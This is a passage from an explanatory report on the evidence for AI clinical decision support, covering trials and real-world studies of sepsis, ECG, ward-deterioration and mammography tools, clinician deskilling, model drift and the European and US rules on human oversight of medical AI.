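| Clinic with many failures | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures were more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients within the same clinic. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it is still compatible with no effect.

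Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care have an effect that large, so an unclear result was always likely. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. This trial also could not rule out rare harm from the AI. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

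The AI improved the records. Physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. But specific decisions barely changed. Among patients with a high fever, 42% in the AI group received the right antibiotic treatment (which could mean none), against 46% in the other group. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% and 5.5% of the adults, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever group was small, but neither result shows the improvement that the ratings would suggest.

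### How officers handled the red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

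At most 195 of those 716 unjustified responses were full compliance, and at most 82 concerned advice that the physicians did not rate as safe. So in at least 439 cases, the officer followed advice that the physicians rated as safe only partly or not at all, and the reviewers found no good reason for this. Under-reliance was a much bigger problem here than automation bias, as it was in Campagner and colleagues' datasets. It may also help explain why better advice did not clearly improve outcomes.

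The reviewers may have been too harsh, because they were not in the room and an officer may have known that the patient could not stay for a test. Korom and colleagues found that some officers typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late to be much use. A hospital could fix that by changing when staff write their notes, without changing how much they trust AI.

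Reviewing red alerts also cannot reveal mistakes for which no alert appeared, but the 2025 study has some evidence on those. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of records where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% where it was green. The colours are informative, but an officer who treats green as an all-clear would miss many errors.

### Heart tracings and heart attacks

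Patients in hospital die often enough for a trial to count deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. A program used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying. For a random half of the patients, the doctor received the program's report, plus a warning if the risk was high.

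Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups over time, was 0.83. Its confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.99, only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk tracings (hazard ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the warnings caused it, and those patients also received more intensive care.

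Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the other group. This reduction of more than 90% looks implausibly large. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so the true effect may be far smaller. The researchers cannot say exactly how the alerts saved lives, and several declared a financial interest in the system, as the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reports that this was the only randomised trial it covered that showed a mortality benefit as the main outcome.

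The alert did not name a disease, so a doctor who learned that a tracing predicted death still had to work out why. An alert like this might prompt someone to look again at the breathless man with heart failure, but a doctor would still have to suspect a clot and order the scan to find it.

A similar idea failed in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. That program searched hospital patients' electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart, which an ultrasound scan can confirm. In the AI group, doctors ordered the scan for 17.1% of patients and 4.3% died, compared with 17.3% and 4.5% in the other group. There was also no difference between the groups among patients the program rated high-risk. Because doctors did not scan more patients, the program had little chance of reducing deaths.

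AI can also speed up a treatment that everyone agrees the patient needs. The cardiovascular review describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which a program looked for heart attacks on ECGs and alerted staff. For emergency patients, the median time from arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without. The 14-minute difference matters because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked, but it does not measure lives saved.

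### Patients who get worse on the ward

Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes well before the patient's pulse or blood pressure changes much. The CONCERN system uses these patterns to calculate a risk score, which it shows to the patient's whole team every hour as a green, yellow or red icon. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 units in four US hospitals and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

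There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 among 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch calculates this as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.644 (confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), a stronger result than the Taiwanese one. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings.

Those transfers also make the death counts harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so the 181 and 265 deaths include only patients whose first such event was death. Someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would not be counted. More patients with the icon went to intensive care, so more of their deaths could have been missed, and the true reduction in deaths may be smaller than 36%.

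CONCERN is also not an independent second opinion. Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center, in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, that the system would not work without the nurses' judgement. It brings nurses' concerns to the attention of doctors, who may never read the notes that show them. If the nurses have noticed nothing, the program has little evidence to use and will probably miss the same patient.

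*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of risk scores on an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia. The scores drew on continuous heart and breathing monitors. Over 10,422 visits, the display did not reduce deaths and emergencies such as cardiac arrest. The scores were still informative, because patients with a large spike stayed in hospital twice as long as others (6.8 days against 3.4).

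The display did not require staff to act, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because CONCERN's icon did not require a response either. The Virginian trial also had trouble keeping its groups separate. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to exclude those patients from the analysis from the time of the move. Sicker patients tended to be moved to beds with displays, apparently because clinicians valued the tool, and this weakened the trial's comparison.

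*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a trial in several South Korean hospitals. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients switch from ordinary care to the AI system at different times, in random order. Every group eventually gets the system, which can make hospitals more willing to join.

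### Stroke and sepsis

The largest stroke trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with more than 21,600 patients. Hospitals in the AI group received software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) reports that patients at these hospitals had fewer new vascular events, such as another stroke, within three months and received better care by the trial's quality measures. The headline of NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) also reports fewer deaths, but the association's summary of the results does not mention this.

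Staff knew which hospitals had the software, and it had several functions. A patient may have avoided a second stroke because the software corrected a diagnosis, or because it reminded a doctor to prescribe a standard drug. The trial therefore does not show that doctors and AI corrected each other's diagnoses. BMJ Group reports that the researchers see the software's main use in hospital care and preventing further strokes, especially where resources are short.

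*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in the care of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model read patients' records and gave doctors feedback, almost in real time, on whether care met a US national standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, and that the model's judgements matched those of expert reviewers 92% of the time. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly.

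With 301 patients, the trial was far too small to show whether the feedback saves lives. Scientific American describes a much larger study that linked another warning system, TREWS, to lower sepsis mortality, but that study was not randomised.

### Comparing the trials

| Trial | What the AI did | What people could still correct | What improved | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Scored and marked mammograms | One or two radiologists read every image | Cancers found, reading time | Interval cancers, false alarms |
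| AI Consult | Checked the record during the visit | Officers could reject any alert | Ratings of diagnoses and plans | Treatment failure |
| ECG risk alerts | Warned of a high risk of death | Doctors chose tests and treatment | Deaths within 90 days | |
| ECG search for weak hearts | Flagged likely cases | Doctors decided whether to scan | | Scans, deaths |
| CONCERN | Displayed nurses' concern as a score | Staff decided whether to act | Deaths, length of stay | |
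| Risk display in Virginia | Displayed risk from monitors | Staff decided whether to act | | Deaths and emergencies |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | Read scans, recommended treatment | Doctors decided on treatment | New vascular events, care quality | |
| Sepsis feedback | Checked care against a standard | Doctors could ignore the feedback | Compliance | Intensive care, deaths |

In both trials that reported fewer deaths, the use of intensive care also changed. Patients with high-risk tracings in Taiwan received more of it, and unplanned transfers to it rose with CONCERN. In the trial on weak hearts, doctors did not measurably change what they did, and outcomes did not improve. Even an accurate alert therefore helps patients only if staff act on it. A hospital that buys one should check within weeks whether staff order more scans or see patients sooner, without waiting years to count deaths.

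These trials provide much more evidence about AI correcting clinicians than about clinicians correcting AI. All of them compared clinicians with and without AI. Only the review of AI Consult's red alerts examined how people responded to individual pieces of advice, and just 42 of those 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. None of the trials had a group in which the AI decided alone, so none can show complementarity.

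The closest study to such a comparison is ScreenTrustCAD, a non-randomised Swedish study in which radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers and the AI alone found 2% fewer, though the AI's confidence interval (7% fewer to 4% more) is also consistent with it finding slightly more. Adding a radiologist to the AI thus increased the number of cancers found by about 6%.

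## Observation of systems in everyday use

Records from everyday use cover far more patients than trials do. PRAIM, a German study of breast screening, included 461,818 women, more than four times as many as MASAI. Records on that scale can reveal rare harms and show how well a system works when patients, staff or software change. But nobody assigns the AI at random. Hospitals decide when to install it, and clinicians decide when to open it and which alerts to act on. Patients whose care involved AI may therefore differ from other patients in ways that also affect recovery.

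### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have long used sepsis alerts. These programs recalculate each patient's risk every few minutes from the hospital record and warn staff when it passes a threshold. Epic Systems, whose record software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it properly.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

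Doctors already knew about most of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught and had given antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which helps little with the cases they overlook.

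### When treatment has already begun

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 2:20. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model appears to have been 40 minutes early, but its score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics.

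*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much this inflates accuracy. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and changed only the point after which it ignored the model's scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
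| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An alert that follows such an order cannot correct a missed diagnosis, and it may do harm if the doctor takes it as independent confirmation.

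An earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less information, so some loss of accuracy is expected, but it may be small. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested another model and excluded all scores after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. The model's AUROC fell slightly for one definition of sepsis and did not fall for two others.

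### The newer Epic models

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores calculated before the doctors' first relevant order. The new version can therefore warn of sepsis that doctors have not yet recognised.

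It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case in the 12 hours before it developed, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number without making them more accurate.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. Doctors may have spotted many of the excluded cases easily, but the model would not have helped with them.

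Epic says that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives.

Children's emergency departments have a separate model, and TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (2026) reports a test of it on 166,943 visits in New York. The model detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, but only 22% of those among Black children, and 3% of its alerts were correct. TechTarget mentions in the model's favour that 99% of the children it cleared did not have sepsis, but only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so clearing every child would have been correct more than 99.8% of the time.

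Epic replied that the study used different criteria for sepsis than the model, and that each hospital configures the model for its patients. Epic also pointed to a children's hospital in Atlanta where patients with sepsis received fluids faster after the hospital began using the model.

### TREWS and the meaning of a prompt response

When most alerts are false, staff start to dismiss them without looking, which is known as alert fatigue. TREWS, a sepsis alert system that five US hospitals used, seems to have largely avoided this. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At one hospital, TREWS waited for a sign of organ damage before it raised an alert. Waiting makes an alert more credible but gives doctors less warning.

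In 2022 Adams and colleagues found that sepsis patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were about 18% less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert was not. The comparison adjusted for measured differences between the groups, such as how ill the patients were.

A prompt response to an alert may reflect good care without itself improving survival. Suppose 600 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 10% die, and 400 are on overstretched wards, where 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on the well-staffed wards and 30% on the overstretched ones, but confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Then 72 of the 600 patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly die (12%), compared with 68 of the 400 whose alerts are not (17%). Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by almost a third, but the whole difference comes from the wards.

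Differences between patients can create the same illusion. Doctors confirm an alert at once when a feverish patient has an obvious infection, but they take longer when the symptoms are vague, and those patients are also harder to treat. The bias can run the other way if staff respond fastest to the patients closest to death. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences, and staffing and vague symptoms are difficult to record.

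Bayesian Health, which sells a sepsis monitor, cites the study as validation. In its announcement, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (2026), the company presents the 18% as the result of clinicians acting on its alerts in time. The 18% is still an association, and clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not prove that the alerts save lives.

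### COMPOSER, before and after

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared all patients before and after two San Diego emergency departments switched on the sepsis alert COMPOSER in December 2022, which avoided sorting patients by how staff responded. COMPOSER sends its alert to the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. If a patient is too unlike those in its training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk estimate, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month.

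Over the next five months, 9.5% of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (plausible range 9.8% to 13.0%), or 22 more deaths.

The 11.4% death rate was a statistical forecast of what would have happened without COMPOSER. The actual rate in the two years before the launch was 10.3%, and a simple comparison with that rate gives about nine lives saved. The other 13 depend on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The forecast accounted for the season and how ill the patients were, and it may be right, since the five months included a winter. But there was no hospital without COMPOSER to check it against over the same months.

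The fall in deaths was also clear at only one of the two hospitals. Doctors and nurses did follow the standard steps of sepsis care more often than expected (in 53.4% of cases, against 48.4%), which could plausibly explain fewer deaths.

Comparing patients by how nurses replied to the alert raises the same problem as in the TREWS study. For an 80-year-old man with typical values, the expected time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Notifying the doctor may have saved time, but patients who do not seem infected would wait longer for antibiotics anyway.

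Boussina and colleagues write that their study design does not allow firm conclusions about cause. Clairyon (2026), which now sells COMPOSER, nevertheless describes it as "proven to significantly reduce sepsis mortality".

A similar claim followed when 11 hospitals in New Jersey introduced Epic's Deterioration Index, a more general warning score. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The 18% in the headline is the fall in the odds of death after adjusting for risk. Without adjustment the odds fell by 24%, so measured differences between the patients explain roughly a quarter of the improvement, and unmeasured ones could explain more. Staff did act differently, with emergency teams attending 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%.

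Together, studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments suggest a benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where there was an alert (confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove any bias the studies share, such as sepsis care improving over the years. Boussina and colleagues mention a randomised trial of a sepsis alert that found fewer deaths but had only 142 patients.

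### A safety net for mammograms

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study in which the AI could correct radiologists without first influencing them. The study ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is usual in Germany, and any that either found suspicious went to a conference for discussion. Each radiologist could choose between an ordinary viewer and one with AI from Vara. Vara, the company behind Leibig and colleagues' simulation, also employed some of PRAIM's researchers.

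The AI viewer worked much as Leibig and colleagues had proposed. It labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in advance and raised an alert about a highly suspicious scan only after the radiologist had cleared it. Vara calls this alert the safety net. The table shows what happened to the scans of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

| Stage | Scans |
|---|---|
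| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had cleared it, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors found cancer | 204 |

These 204 cancers were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, and 142 of them were invasive. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, so they were not dismissing alerts out of habit. They rejected 1,156. It takes two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer, and therefore how often the radiologists were right.

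The safety net added at most 204 cancer detections. The researchers' claim that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is too strong, because for 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other read the scan independently and could have sent it to the conference anyway.

Radiologists corrected the AI much less often. Among the 154,891 scans that the AI labelled normal in this group, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have avoided 94 false alarms for each cancer it missed.

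The "normal" label may also have made radiologists less likely to find these cancers. In the comparison group, where the AI rated the scans but radiologists did not use its viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans the AI rated normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36, but they found 20. Automation bias is one possible reason, but they sent about the same share of these scans to the conference (5.2% against 5.1%), which suggests they were still checking them. The numbers of cancers are small and different radiologists read the two sets of scans, so the gap may be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists.

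### How radiologists' choices affected the result

PRAIM's main result depends on statistical adjustment because the radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This left the AI group with more of the easy scans.

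| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment compared scans read by the same pair of radiologists and given the same AI label (normal or not). It more than doubled the increase in cancers detected, to 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The conclusion that AI finds more cancers without more false alarms therefore holds only if the adjustment is right.

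The researchers tested the adjustment with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if no bias remains. It showed an effect of 0.8%, with a range from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could have missed a moderate bias. The study's agreement with MASAI, which did randomise women, is a better reason to believe that AI support raises detection. As in that trial, some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. In-situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women.

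### Loss of skill

A doctor who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

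Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

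Other explanations are harder to rule out. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients were also different, and fewer of those in the second period may have had adenomas. Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal" because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

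Beginners could be affected differently, since they have less skill to lose and the software's marks might teach them what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better colonoscopies. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one unusually skilled trainee could have changed the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) describes a larger effort to track learning and loss of skill through Norway's national colonoscopy registry. It also notes that studies have cast doubt on how much the software improves detection outside trials.

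Doctors who lose skill could correct fewer of an AI's mistakes, because they can catch a mistake only by seeing what the AI did not. In the earlier example with 500 lung clots, the AI misses 75, and a doctor who independently finds 80% of clots catches 60 of them. If the doctor's unaided detection fell by 21%, the same proportion as in Poland, the doctor would catch only about 47. The number of clots that both miss would rise from 15 to 28.

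A hospital might not notice for a long time that its doctors had become worse at finding clots without AI. The doctor and the AI together would find 94% of the clots instead of 97%, and the AI would look as good as ever. The decline would become obvious only when the software failed or was used on a kind of patient it handled badly. The hospital would find out sooner if it had doctors read some cases without AI and compared their results from year to year.

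### Drift after launch

An AI system's accuracy can change after launch even if its software stays the same, because hospitals replace scanners, attract different patients and revise how staff fill in records. Engineers call this change in accuracy "drift".

An AI system can need adjustment as soon as it is introduced at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 archived mammograms from British screening services, where it had higher sensitivity than the first radiologist. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the archive that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold, which they were able to do before any woman's result depended on it.

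Thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would miss many more cases. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

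Evidence about one version of an AI system may not apply to the next. Vara updated its product ten times during the PRAIM study and changed the underlying AI models three times, so the study's results are an average over all of these versions.

Alerts can also distort the data that hospitals use to check them. A common definition of sepsis requires that a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with a harmless fever, the record may show a case of sepsis that the model correctly predicted. Conversely, if early treatment stops an infection before it damages any organs, a useful alert may be recorded as a false alarm. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues checked for the first problem and found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new version came into use. This is reassuring, though the two kinds of error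 could have cancelled out.

### Incident reports and recalls

Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States must report to the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily. These reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as a program that attaches its result to the wrong patient's scan. A manufacturer can recall a device with a known fault, which for software often means issuing a correction.

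Incident reports are a poor way to find missed diagnoses. If an AI clears a breathless man's scan and he dies at home of a lung clot, his doctor may never hear of it. Even if the doctor learns that a clot killed him, nobody will file a report unless someone looks at the old scan again, notices that the AI had cleared it and decides that the software was at fault rather than the doctor. False alarms are easier to see, but few people would report a needless scan.

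Some AI systems have not counted as medical devices. Bayesian Health says continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight, so hospitals would have had no reason to report a missed case as a device failure.

The FDA warns against calculating error rates from its reports, because it does not know how many errors go unreported or how often people use each device. Suppose one program has 40 reports after two million scans and another has four after 50,000. The first has ten times as many reports but a quarter of the reported error rate (2 per 100,000 scans against 8). If users of the first program report one error in 100 and users of the second report one in ten, the first program's true error rate is higher, at 200 per 100,000 scans against 80.

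To estimate an error rate, a hospital has to check patients whether or not anyone has complained. Wong and colleagues could count the 1,709 sepsis cases that Epic's first model missed because they looked at every patient with sepsis, including those who had not triggered an alert.

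## What law, liability and safe practice require

Rules in both Europe and the United States rely on clinicians to notice mistakes made by the AI systems they use. The planted-error experiments suggest that clinicians notice only some of these mistakes, so patients' safety also depends on what courts reward and what hospitals check themselves.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

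- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- reject or reverse the output in any particular case, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The maker of a program that looks for lung clots could probably satisfy most of this list by stating how often the program misses small clots, warning about automation bias and letting the doctor overrule an all-clear. The doctor could still accept a wrong all-clear. Article 14 requires that doctors be able to override the AI, but nobody has to show that they do so in the right cases. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. In the Pakistani trial, however, planted errors misled physicians even after 20 hours of training. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only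 when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, not when it makes a diagnosis.

Article 14 of the act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, which might sometimes mean reviewing a sample of decisions instead of approving each one. Vinas and colleagues read the act as forbidding AI to work autonomously in health care, which is stricter than what Article 14 requires.

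Article 14 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, and *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that this covers most AI-enabled devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed that date by a year. The act lists emergency triage systems separately, and the rules for that list start on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that listed systems already on sale by then have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

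The duty may change again before it applies to devices. During the negotiations, two European Parliament committees proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where its requirements would not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations attached to it, and that the replacement safeguards would have no guaranteed date. Legislators left devices where they were, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, points out that the requirements therefore still apply directly.

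However, the Commission can now limit the act's requirements where other laws contain equivalent ones. It has also proposed revising device law to make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee backed removing the overlapping AI requirements and asked the Commission to write rules specifically for AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The duty to oversee medical AI will therefore probably survive, but perhaps in a different law and with different wording.

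### When American device rules apply

In the United States, oversight depends first on whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA explains in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, how it applies the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
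- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads CT scans for clots is therefore a device, even if it explains its results well. A language model that reads the breathless man's record might be exempt if it listed the findings and guidelines behind its advice. But the FDA does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry cannot properly review the basis for the advice. A decision about a suspected lung clot may well be time-critical.

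In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance had treated such software as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition rests on a doubtful assumption, that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation can catch a bad one. In one experiment, physicians gave up far more of their right answers when the model's wrong advice came with a citation. The stated basis can also be true but incomplete. If the model attributes the man's breathlessness to his heart failure and cites his history, his doctor can confirm the history in seconds but will not learn that nobody has looked at the man's legs.

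The exemption also means that hospitals have to find the software's failures themselves, because the manufacturer does not have to get FDA clearance or file device reports.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

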